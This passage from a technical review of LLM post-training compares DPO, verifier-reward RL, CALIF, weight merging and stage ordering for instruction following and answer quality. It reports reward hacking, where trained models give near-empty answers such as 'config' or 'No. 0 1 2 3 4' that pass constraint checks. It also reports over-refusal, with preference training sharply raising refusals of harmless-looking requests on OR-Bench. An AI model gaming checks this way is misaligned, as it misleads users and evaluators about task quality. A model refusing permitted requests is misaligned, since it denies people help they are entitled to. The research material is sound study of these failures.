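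The figures also don't show that preference training caused the failures. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which also went through preference training, broke 7% of the limits, while the pretrained model it came from broke 72% and wrote 1,935 words on average. A fair test would compare a supervised model before and after preference training, and these figures don't include that comparison.

The paper identifies a plausible cause in the data. Released preference datasets contain few prompts with a length limit, and their labels usually favour the longer answer. The paper used 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers. The preferred answer was clearly longer in 1,894 of them and clearly shorter in 1,083.

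Their remedy, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), makes new pairs out of old ones. Suppose that labellers preferred a 200-word answer to an 80-word one. LIFT adds the limit "210 words or less" to the prompt and keeps the label. It then makes a second copy with a limit somewhere between the two lengths, say 120 words, and reverses the label, because the longer answer now breaks the rule. DPO then trains on the original pairs and the new ones together. (By this rule 1,894 labels should reverse, although the paper gives the number as 1,083.)

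A Llama-3-8B model trained this way answered a request for help with handwriting in 12, 31 and 70 words when the limits were 20, 40 and 80, and in 456 words with no limit. LIFT models broke fewer limits than existing models and had higher win rates, although the benchmark counts any answer over the limit as a loss.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, extended the idea to other constraints. They had a language model alter one constraint in an instruction, and used programs to find answers that satisfied the old version, the new one or both. The same answer can then be preferred for one instruction and rejected for the other. After DPO on such pairs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 71.2% to 90.7% on held-out IFEval prompts and from 26.5% to 32.0% on IFBench. The held-out set had only 108 prompts, and the training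 instructions also came from IFEval, so part of the first gain comes from training on similar prompts. Still, a preference loss can teach a model to follow instructions if the labels depend on the constraint.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

Most developers don't build their pairs so carefully. *Tülu 3* (2024) describes a recipe of supervised training, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Pyatkin and colleagues published scores for the 8-billion-parameter model after each stage.

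| Tülu 3 8B after | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Automatic checks | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |

DPO improved both kinds of score. The gain on IFEval is about three standard errors, while the gain on IFBench could be due to chance. These results show no sign that the preference stage erased instruction-following learned from demonstrations.

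But the preference data may have included examples that teach instruction-following, as the later Olmo 3 recipe does. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), about 42,000 of the recipe's 150,000 DPO pairs concern precise instructions, and 6,667 of those draw on work by the Tülu 3 team. The supervised data contain 137,000 such examples out of 2.1 million, a much smaller share. Training without the precise-instruction pairs might give a different result, and the scores by stage can't rule that out.

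### Apertus 1.5

The best recent evidence that a model can both follow instructions and give answers people prefer comes from Apertus 1.5, in which preference training follows training with automatic checks. Xu and colleagues reported these scores for the 70-billion-parameter model. Multi-IF tests checkable instructions over several turns in multiple languages, and the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

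| Apertus 1.5 70B after | IFEval | Multi-IF | AlpacaEval | Mean length (tokens) | Refusals on OR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage | 83.5 | 78.0 | 22.6 | 367 | 2.9 |
| Automatic checks | 90.8 | 86.3 | 25.9 | 253 | 24.7 |
| DPO | 89.8 | 85.7 | 59.4 | 495 | 67.6 |

The preference stage nearly doubled answer length and more than doubled the win rate, while IFEval and Multi-IF scores fell by a point or less. A one-point fall on IFEval is smaller than the benchmark's standard error.

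The 8-billion-parameter model did better still. Its developers used online DPO, in which the model writes a dozen answers to each prompt during training, a judge model scores them, and DPO trains on the best and the worst. Applying this directly to the supervised model raised its IFEval score from 80.2 to 86.1, about the same as reinforcement learning with automatic checks (85.8). The judge scored only helpfulness and ran no checks, although some prompts contained constraints.

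The appendix gives a less reassuring result for the 70-billion-parameter model, which went through two kinds of DPO. The first used stored answers written by 24 other models and cut the average of IFEval and Multi-IF from 88.5 to 84.1, as answers grew from 253 to 501 tokens. Online DPO then brought the average back to 87.8, so the final score is within one point of the original despite the earlier drop.

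Errors by the judge models may explain part of the loss. In a separate test, the model that labelled the stored answers picked the better response to prompts with precise instructions only 41% of the time when prompted to rate instruction following, and 43% when prompted to rate helpfulness. It scored at least 72% in every other category. A judge this poor at detecting constraints will often prefer an answer that breaks one. The judge for online DPO scored 46%, but it was choosing among answers from a model that already met most constraints, so its errors did less damage. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two steps also differed in other settings.

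The last column shows refusal rates on the hard subset of OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses requests that only look harmful. During the preference stage, the rate rose from 25% to 68%, and for the smaller model from 8% to 79%. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so the developers trust only the trend. But a model that refuses more requests is following fewer instructions in the everyday sense, and a program that counts words and bullet points doesn't detect this.

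### Training on the checks

A developer who wants a model to follow instructions more closely can use the checks as the reward. This verifier reward, written $r_{\text{ver}}$, is typically the share of a prompt's constraints that the answer meets.

Pyatkin and colleagues first compared two ways of using this signal on the same 31,751 prompts. For DPO, they collected answers from five other models and paired an answer that met every constraint with one that missed at least one. For GRPO, the model wrote its own answers and the programs scored them. When training started from the supervised Tülu 3 model, GRPO reached 85.8% on IFEval and DPO reached 76.9%. When it started from the DPO model, GRPO reached 89.7% and DPO reached 79.7%. On IFBench, the differences were 3.4 and 1.3 points, which are too small to be very meaningful.

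Pairs for DPO are also hard to find when prompts are difficult. The five models met every constraint on only 6% to 26% of the prompts the team first generated, and 2% of those successes were on prompts with five constraints. GRPO doesn't need a perfect answer from another model, and it can reward an answer for meeting three of five constraints.

The team then trained the Tülu 3 DPO model for longer on the checks, with up to five or six constraints per prompt. In a second run, they added a preference reward model, which affected the reward only for answers that met at least some of the constraints. Those answers gained 1 if they scored above 7, roughly the reward model's average, and lost 0.5 otherwise.

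| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained further on checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained further on checks and a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on the checks lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12 points, over half of what DPO had added. Mathematics and general knowledge scores fell by only one or two points. GPT-4.1, given the prompts without their constraints, also rated the answers lower than the original model's. In one example, a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and wants at least 972 words, some highlighted text and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The answer never mentions flowers and repeats the keywords in bold over and over.

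With the preference reward, the model kept most of its AlpacaEval score but lost three quarters of the gain on IFBench. None of the three models is best on everything, which is consistent with a trade-off but could also result from two imperfect rewards.

The amount of such training seems to matter. In the original Tülu 3 recipe and in Apertus 1.5, the stage with automatic checks slightly raised AlpacaEval scores. Instruction-following prompts made up only 23% of the Apertus mixture, which also included mathematics, code and other tasks, whereas here they made up all of it.

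### Near-empty answers that pass

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in much stronger models. They used IFBench's programs to check whether answers satisfied the constraints, and judge models to rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer met the request, ignoring the constraints. Frontier models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality answers. All of them answered the requests well when the constraints were removed, so they were capable of better answers.

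The most extreme example came from DeepSeek V4 Pro. It answered a question with an explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the same question came with the condition that the answer contain exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed IFBench's check but which the judges rated 2.00. Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores.

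Olmo 3 allows a closer comparison than models from different companies, which differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Its developers released models from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. In all three before-and-after pairs, constraint satisfaction rose and response quality fell. That stage also included training on other tasks, so the instruction-following reward may not be the only cause.

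In a controlled test, Yoon and colleagues trained five models on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The models were Tülu 3 8B DPO and two sizes of Qwen3, each size with and without written reasoning before the answer. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Quality fell in all five models, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

Some loss would occur even with perfect optimisation. Suppose that 95% of a model's answers to a prompt are full and 5% are bare, and that 10% of the full answers and all of the bare ones meet the constraint. Discarding every answer that fails leaves 9.5 full answers for every 5 bare ones. The bare share therefore rises from 5% to 34%, even though training selected only for meeting the constraint.

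Even on prompts where the model had met the constraint before training, quality fell by 1.26 points after training. For example, one user asked what a Python function does and wanted no word repeated more than five times. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave a decent three-sentence explanation that met this limit. After training, it answered only "config".

### The half that the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues traced the problem to what the reward omits. Write $x$ for the request and $c$ for the constraint. By Bayes' rule, the log probability of an answer $y$ given both is

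$$\log p(y\mid x,c) = \log p(c\mid x,y) + \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(c\mid x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one with the highest sum of the other two. The first term measures whether the answer meets the constraint, and the second measures how plausible it is as a reply to the request. The verifier reward replaces the first term and leaves out the second. "I like the beach" and a careful one-sentence summary of the post both meet the limit, so they get the same reward, even though "I like the beach" is a far less likely reply to "Summarise this post".

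The obvious repair is to reward the second term too. To estimate it, the team used the average log probability per token that the model from before this training gives the answer when it sees only the request:

$$\ell(y;x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Adding this directly failed. Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat predictable phrases, its answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality fell to 1.91, below even that of the model trained on the checks alone. Stiennon and colleagues had already found with summaries that plausible text isn't necessarily good.

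Their working method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a range of plausibility instead of a maximum. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraint and once without. The average log probabilities of these two answers, both calculated from the request alone, become the lower bound $\ell_0$ and the upper bound $\ell_1$. The reward for a new answer with average log probability $\ell$ is then

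$$r_{\text{CALIF}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r_{\text{ver}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{ver}}>0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and the bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the bounds are in the wrong order, no answer gets the bonus, and answers above $\ell_1$ still get nothing. If the bounds for the beach post were −1.5 and −0.8, "I like the beach", at perhaps −5, would get 1. A careful one-sentence summary at −1.2 would get 1.1, and a single sentence that repeats a stock phrase, at −0.4, would get nothing.

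Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter, because GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average. Once most of the answers to a prompt meet the constraint, the bonus largely determines which ones score above average.

| Average of five models | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

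Both bounds are needed. In tests on Qwen3-1.7B, removing the lower bound let quality fall to 2.16, as low as with the verifier reward alone, and removing the upper bound brought back some of the padding. Using a stronger KL penalty instead worked less well. At the value of $\beta$ that preserved the model's original quality of 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, while CALIF reached 28.8% with quality at 4.01.

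CALIF also helped on three broader benchmarks that score answers against written criteria, many of which a program can't check. It improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the verifier reward alone did so in 14.

### A trade-off or a faulty reward?

Much of the damage from verifier training was avoidable. CALIF improved both scores at once, so the original models weren't Pareto-optimal. On prompts where a model met the constraint both before and after training, CALIF left quality unchanged (+0.01). For example, one user wanted definitions of four kinds of music in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullets. The model trained on the verifier reward printed only the marks and the four names, while the CALIF model also gave the definitions.

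No method that Yoon and colleagues tried avoided the whole loss. CALIF kept less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction. Replacing its likelihood bonus with one from a judge model usually raised quality but always lowered constraint satisfaction, so a trade-off remained. Verifier training also produced both its largest gains in constraint satisfaction and its largest losses in quality on constraints about individual words, which were hardest for the original models. Some constraints must make an answer worse. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. They removed test prompts on which a model could satisfy only one half of the request, but a constraint that can be met can still lower the quality of the answer.

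Judge models produced every quality score in these experiments, so the size of the remaining trade-off depends on how they score. Yoon and colleagues instructed their judge to look for depth and creativity, but gave it the request without its constraint. If a user wants an answer in 20 words, a perfect one will probably lose marks for lack of depth, so part of the measured fall in quality may come from following the constraint. Judge models also usually favor longer answers, which would add to this effect, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers shrank from 485 tokens to 152 under the verifier reward and grew to 550 under CALIF. An answer like "config" is still poor, but these problems make the average scores hard to interpret, and neither team asked people to rate the answers.

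A benchmark can also give the worst answers no credit. The evaluation in *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, gives zero to any answer that is incoherent, highly repetitive or in the wrong language, however many constraints it meets. The flower-shop answer would score zero under this rule. The list of four musical forms would probably pass because it is coherent and in the right language, even though it is useless to someone who wanted definitions.

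## Ways of training for both objectives

CALIF preserved answer quality by changing the reward. Developers can also change how they combine the two kinds of training, by putting both aims into one loss, training two models separately and merging their weights, reordering the stages, or training on every kind of data at once. Some evidence comes from experiments that compared methods on the same model and data, but most recent evidence comes from companies describing how they built a particular model, which makes it harder to tell what caused the result.

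### One combined loss

The simplest change to DPO is to reward the preferred answer's own probability as well as its lead over the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right]$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred answer, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the new term. That term is the supervised loss per token, with the preferred answer as the demonstration.

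The extra term discourages likelihood displacement. In the earlier example, the preferred answer fell from a probability of 0.5 to 0.1 and the rejected one from 0.4 to 0.001, which lowered the DPO loss by 0.68. If each answer is a single token, the same change raises the extra term by $1.61\kappa$. The total loss therefore rises when $\kappa$ is above 0.42, and training no longer favours the change. At $\kappa = 0.2$ the total loss still falls, so a small weight may not prevent displacement.

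ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, drops the separate supervised stage altogether. Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced it in 2024, and Pentyala, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAFT*, describe it as an attempt to replace supervised training and DPO with a single optimisation. For one comparison, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w\mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}$$

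$P$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison term relative to the imitation term. ORPO has no reference model, so it doesn't need memory for a frozen copy, but it relies on the imitation term to limit the model's drift, as the KL penalty does in other methods. In the example above, with $\lambda = 1$, displacement would raise the ORPO loss from 1.20 to 2.31.

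Both losses can be computed from comparisons alone, because the preferred answers also serve as demonstrations. But a preferred answer may only be the better of two poor ones, so giving the imitation term a large weight could make the model worse, as happened when Olmo 3 was trained only to imitate the preferred answers.

These losses also don't protect what a model learned from other demonstrations. If the comparisons contain no requests for a one-sentence summary, the imitation term doesn't help preserve the model's ability to write one. PPO-ptx has the same limitation. A loss like $\mathcal{L}_\lambda$ can protect that behaviour because it includes the original demonstrations, but developers then have to use both datasets throughout training. Fernando and colleagues got good results with DPO, both with this kind of loss and with ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, which alternate between the two objectives.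 The PPO version that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tried did badly.

### Separate training, then merging

PAFT keeps the two losses apart until the end. Starting from the same pretrained model, Pentyala and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on demonstrations and another on comparisons with DPO. Each adapter amounts to a list of changes to the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$. In the simplest version of merging, called task arithmetic, the final model is

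$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + a\,\delta_{\text{SFT}} + b\,\delta_{\text{DPO}}$$

where $\delta$ stands for each adapter's changes and $a$ and $b$ are weights the developer chooses. The two runs can happen at the same time, and neither can overwrite the other.

Adding or averaging the weights of two networks can work because fine-tuning usually moves a model only a short way, and over short distances the loss often curves upwards like a bowl, so a point between two models does at least as well as the two do on average. The loss in the one-parameter example has this shape everywhere. The supervised stage ended at $\theta = 10$, and an overlong DPO stage moved the parameter to −10. Mixing three parts of the supervised model with one part of the DPO model gives $\theta = 5$, the joint optimum, and the average loss drops from 2.50 to 0.08. An even mix gives $\theta = 0$ and a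 loss of 0.35. Merging can undo a preference stage that went too far, and trying another ratio takes no further training.

When two models' weights are far apart, the loss may be higher between them than at either one. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. With weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1) it returns the input unchanged, but with their average, (0, 0), it always returns zero. Models that start from the same parameters are less likely to be separated by a region of higher loss, so merging methods generally need models with a common ancestor.

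Even models with similar weights can interfere with each other when merged. If supervised training raises a weight by 0.6 and DPO lowers it by 0.5, averaging the two models leaves a change of only 0.05. TIES, a more elaborate merging method, discards the smallest changes in each model, picks the dominant sign for each weight, and averages only the changes that have that sign. In this case it would keep the 0.6 and drop the −0.5, so the weight would reflect only the supervised training, which may or may not be the better outcome.

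Pentyala and colleagues found that the supervised adapter had changed many more weights than the DPO adapter had, and they thought that these many small changes obscured the important ones. They therefore added a penalty on the total size of the supervised changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\lVert\delta_{\text{SFT}}\rVert_1$$

This pushed over 90% of the supervised changes close to zero. They don't know why DPO's changes were sparse to begin with. A lower learning rate could also make them sparse, since "sparse" here means that most changes fall below a fixed threshold of 0.00001.

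The table gives average percentage scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The demonstrations were 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, and the comparisons came from UltraFeedback.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 63.5 | 58.8 |
| Separate, merged by task arithmetic | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Separate, merged by TIES | 58.9 | 61.1 |
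| Separate with the sparsity penalty, merged by TIES | 65.2 | 66.0 |

Merging beat sequential training on both models if the merging method suited the adapters. When the supervised adapter was trained without the penalty, TIES produced a Mistral model that scored below the pretrained model's 60.9. Adding the penalty fixed this, and it raised the Mistral score of DARE TIES, a variant of TIES, from 57.3 to 64.8. The penalty made little difference to the other three merging methods. Plain averaging did very slightly better without it on both models, contrary to the claim that the penalty always helped.

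Pentyala and colleagues conclude that DPO makes a model lose much of what it learned in supervised training. The Mistral scores are poor evidence for this, because supervised training alone hadn't improved the average, so there was little to lose. On Llama, adding DPO lowered the score by almost four points. However, the training settings came from Zephyr, a model based on Mistral, and may not have suited Llama. None of the six benchmarks tests whether a model follows instructions.

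Merging also makes later repairs awkward. If a merged model has a fault, more supervised training could cause the forgetting that merging was meant to avoid. The alternative is to train another model on the missing behaviour and merge again.

### Averaging a model with its earlier self

Developers who have trained in two stages can average the parameters of the models from before and after the preference stage. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B. They trained it on conversations with a chatbot to get parameters $\theta_0$. They then had it write several answers to each HH-RLHF prompt, fine-tuned it on whichever answer the reward model scored highest, and repeated the process to get $\theta$. The averaged model has parameters $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta$.

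As the reward rose during preference training, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved and then declined. Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA and several other remedies. All of them reduced the damage, but all gave up some reward. Averaging offered better combinations of reward and benchmark scores than nearly any other method. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of the three kinds of benchmark, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the preference data. (That was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.)

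Their explanation is that two models can rely on different clues. Suppose that each model uses $n$ features of the input, that the two models have a share $s$ of these in common, and that each feature fails with probability $p$. An averaged model can draw on both sets, and a larger set is less likely to fail as a whole. For a simplified one-layer classifier, they proved that averaging helps more when two tasks are similar than when they are unrelated, by

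$$F_p\!\left(k\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s}}\right) - F_p(k)$$

where $k = (1-p)\sqrt{n}$ and $F_p$ is a cumulative distribution function, so it never decreases. If the models have no features in common, the quantity in the first bracket is $\sqrt{2}$ times the one in the second. If they have all their features in common, the two are equal and the advantage vanishes.

The layers of a language model closest to its input handle features such as word meanings, which are useful for almost any task, so the theory suggests that averaging should help most there. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and found that averaging only the group nearest the input improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Choosing a separate ratio for each group worked better than using one ratio for all. Using six or nine groups worked slightly worse than using three, probably because the ratios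 were chosen to maximise the reward and began to overfit it.

On the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, averaging with separate ratios raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, which is within sampling error on 805 prompts but shows no sign of harm. Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which by their formula gives the preference-trained model only a fifth of the weight. But the averaged Zephyr scores so close to the original that the supervised model may be the one with a fifth of the weight.

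This comparison was controlled, but it measured abilities that come mainly from pretraining, so it is more relevant to the alignment tax than to instruction following. Developers have recently used merging for other purposes. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes merging supervised models with complementary skills before starting reinforcement learning for CompassMax-V3-Thinking. This doesn't test whether merging can reconcile training on demonstrations with training on preferences.

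### Preference training first

NVIDIA has published two detailed reports on training in stages, and they recommend opposite orders. In the earlier one, *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models on demonstrations, then human preferences, then instructions that a program can check, and finally mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. All stages after the first used GRPO without a KL penalty.

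Preference training came early because it made the models less wordy and repetitive, which helped them finish long chains of reasoning within a length limit. It raised one 8-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 56.7 to 67.2, although the preference data contained no programming prompts.

The effect on checkable instructions was much less favorable. The table lists scores for the 8B unified, 8B thinking and 14B thinking models, in that order. A "thinking" model always reasons in writing before it answers, while the unified model can also answer directly. On ArenaHard, GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to difficult user prompts.

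| After | ArenaHard | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage | 70.0 / 71.7 / 76.9 | 70.8 / 66.3 / 69.8 | 21.2 / 23.2 / 24.3 |
| Preference training | 90.1 / 89.9 / 93.1 | 50.1 / 45.5 / 56.2 | 24.5 / 23.9 / 25.6 |
| Checkable instructions | 88.0 / 86.3 / 90.2 | 90.4 / 83.3 / 81.3 | 40.5 / 42.1 / 40.4 |
| Mathematics, programming and software repair | 87.9 / 85.8 / 89.5 | 90.2 / 83.7 / 81.9 | 40.8 / 41.4 / 41.7 |

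Preference training raised ArenaHard scores by 16 to 20 points and lowered IFEval scores by 14 to 21 points between consecutive checkpoints of the same models. The IFEval drop is far too large to be noise, and it is much larger than the four points that the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 lost in its first round of DPO. Preference training can do serious damage to constraint satisfaction, although it did none in Tülu 3.

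Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward model, which favours qualities that can conflict with strict constraints. They also note that the preference prompts resembled those in IFEval. They suggest that a stronger reward model would reduce the problem, but leave this to future work. IFBench scores rose slightly during the same stage, but the models were already failing three quarters of its prompts, so their scores had less room to fall.

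Training on checkable instructions more than restored the IFEval scores and cost 2 to 4 points on ArenaHard. The developers took precautions to keep that cost down, because rewarding constraints alone had done more harm in early experiments. For the thinking models, they combined the program's verdict with the score from the preference reward model:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat{r}_{\text{pref}}) & \text{if the answer meets the constraints} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

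Here $\hat{r}_{\text{pref}}$ is the answer's preference score relative to the other answers to the same prompt, in standard deviations. An answer that breaks a constraint gets a reward of 0, however good it is otherwise. An answer that follows the constraints gets 1.5 if its quality is average, 1.73 if it is one standard deviation better, and 1.27 if it is one standard deviation worse. Answers that follow the constraints therefore always get a higher reward than answers that don't, and the preference score determines how they rank against each other.

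For the unified model, they instead trained on constraints only when it answered directly, without reasoning first, hoping this would make it less likely to exploit the checks. This lowered ArenaHard scores the least. But the model's best scores in the table come from two different ways of using it, with IFEval measured on direct answers and ArenaHard on answers after reasoning. With reasoning, it scored 85.3 on IFEval.

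### Why later stages did little damage

The last three stages hardly affected performance on either objective. Between the end of instruction training and the final models, ArenaHard scores fell by less than a point and IFEval scores rose or fell by less than a point. Wang, Lee and colleagues argue that models resist forgetting during reinforcement learning because they keep producing their old behaviour, which survives if it still earns a reward. They also kept the prompts for different stages as distinct as possible. In an early experiment, leaving mathematical prompts in the preference data lowered the score on a mathematics competition benchmark by 2%.

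They expect forgetting when two stages reward opposite things on similar prompts, for example short answers in one and detailed explanations in the other. Their table supports this. Preference training and training on checkable instructions both use ordinary requests, and each lowered the other's score. Training on programming, which uses very different prompts, did not change the other scores.

### Instruction training first

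For the next version, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, largely the same team reversed the order (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 30-billion-parameter model that uses 3 billion parameters for each token. After supervised training, they began with checkable instructions and ran preference training several stages later. They chose this order because instruction training could hurt performance on ArenaHard, and their new form of preference training could repair that damage afterwards with a negligible effect on instruction scores.

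IFBench accuracy was 83.1% after instruction training and 82.9% in the finished model, a negligible difference on a benchmark of 300 prompts. The finished model also scored 83.5 on the second version of ArenaHard, compared with 67.7 for NVIDIA's earlier model built from the same pretrained model.

The order of the training stages may not explain the improvement. Preference training ran for about 800 steps with no KL penalty in Nemotron-Cascade, but for about 30 steps with a penalty of 0.03 in Nemotron-Cascade 2. A shorter stage with a KL penalty would probably have done less damage at any point in the sequence. Nemotron-Cascade 2 also used a different reward model, which reasoned about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. This might make it better at detecting when an answer breaks a constraint.

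Yang and colleagues also qualify the word "negligible". When they ran preference training both with and without written reasoning, instruction following fell so much that they could not fully recover it, so they kept only the version with reasoning. They also write that preference training can partly trade off against instruction following.

Neither report includes scores from a fair test of the two orders. Wang, Lee and colleagues tried putting instruction training first and observed "much worse results", but they give no figures. Yang and colleagues say that the best order depends on the model and its data. That is plausible, and if so, other developers can't adopt either order without testing it.

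### Copying the best earlier checkpoints

Nemotron-Cascade 2 still had some regressions after its carefully ordered training, and the team repaired them with on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model learns by writing answers itself, and a teacher model only scores how likely it would have been to write the same thing. The teachers were earlier checkpoints of the same model, each the best at something. One was the supervised model, which was strong at mathematics. Another was the supervised model after preference training alone. The third had been through instruction training and a mixed stage that covered science questions, tool use and structured output.

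Training then goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt from one of these domains and pick the teacher for that domain.
2. Let the student write an answer.
3. Have the teacher read the answer and compute the probability it would have given each token.
4. Compare that with the student's probability for the same token.
5. Make the token more likely if the teacher's probability is higher, and less likely if it is lower.

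The signal for the token at position $t$ is

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the signal is 0.69. If the teacher gives it only 0.01, the signal is −2.3. Averaged over the tokens that the student might write at that point, $a_t$ equals minus the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. The method therefore resembles the KL-penalised objective with the reward removed and a different reference model for each kind of prompt. (The team also skipped tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two between the software that wrote the answers and the software that trained the model.)

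Distillation can work quickly because it scores every token, while a conventional reward gives one score for a whole answer. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, distillation raised accuracy from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, matching the teacher. GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps. The teacher was the supervised model, so distillation restored a skill from the first stage that later stages had weakened.

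The other published comparison used the second version of ArenaHard:

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Preference training | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Preference training | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation reached similar or better scores in a third of the steps, but that count excludes the preference training one of the teachers had already been through. The comparison shows that copying a skill from a trained model is faster than learning it, which is still useful if a developer already has the checkpoints.

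Distillation can teach one student model both behaviours by using two teachers. The instruction teacher can handle prompts with constraints and the preference teacher can handle the rest, so neither has to be good at everything. But each prompt gets only one teacher, which settles any conflict in that prompt without finding an answer that serves both aims better. If a user asks for one sentence and most people would prefer three, the student learns from whichever teacher was assigned to the pool that prompt came from.

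### Training on both in every stage

Another way to avoid conflict between training stages is to give every stage the same aims. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active for each token. After supervised training, its developers ran several stages of reinforcement learning, each covering instruction following, human preference and software tool use. Later stages added safety.

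Each kind of prompt had its own reward. Programs checked constraints such as format, length and required expressions. For preference prompts, a judge model compared the answer with a reference answer from a strong outside model and scored accuracy, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. A penalty discouraged long answers on datasets that tended to produce them.

This kind of joint training differs from the combined reward in Nemotron-Cascade, where a single answer had to satisfy both the program and the preference model. In A.X K2, the reward for an answer to a prompt with constraints seems to have come only from the program's checks and a small bonus for correct format. A bare answer that technically complied could therefore still score well. The preference prompts in the same stage presumably discourage such answers, but only if what the model learns from them carries over to prompts with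 constraints.

SK Telecom mixed capabilities in training because training on one at a time often led the model to exploit that capability's reward while getting worse at behaviours absent from the stage. Between stages, the developers still had to find the model's weakest behaviours, generate new data for them and adjust the proportions of the mix. The result reflects these repeated corrections as much as the mixing itself.

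A.X K2 scored 75.9 on IFBench, up from 63.2 for its predecessor, while six other recent open models scored between 75.7 and 81.4. The new model also had different pretraining and supervised data, so the gain can't be attributed to joint reinforcement learning.

Some pipelines fall between the two approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning, followed by another round of supervised training on reasoning and other tasks, and a final stage that trained helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes the delay in using preference rewards to the fragility of early reasoning skills, which needed the safer signal of fixed rules until they were well established. In CompassMax-V3-Thinking, the second phase of reinforcement learning added e-commerce, tool use and general questions but kept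 the harder prompts from the first phase to guard against forgetting.

### Sequential against joint training

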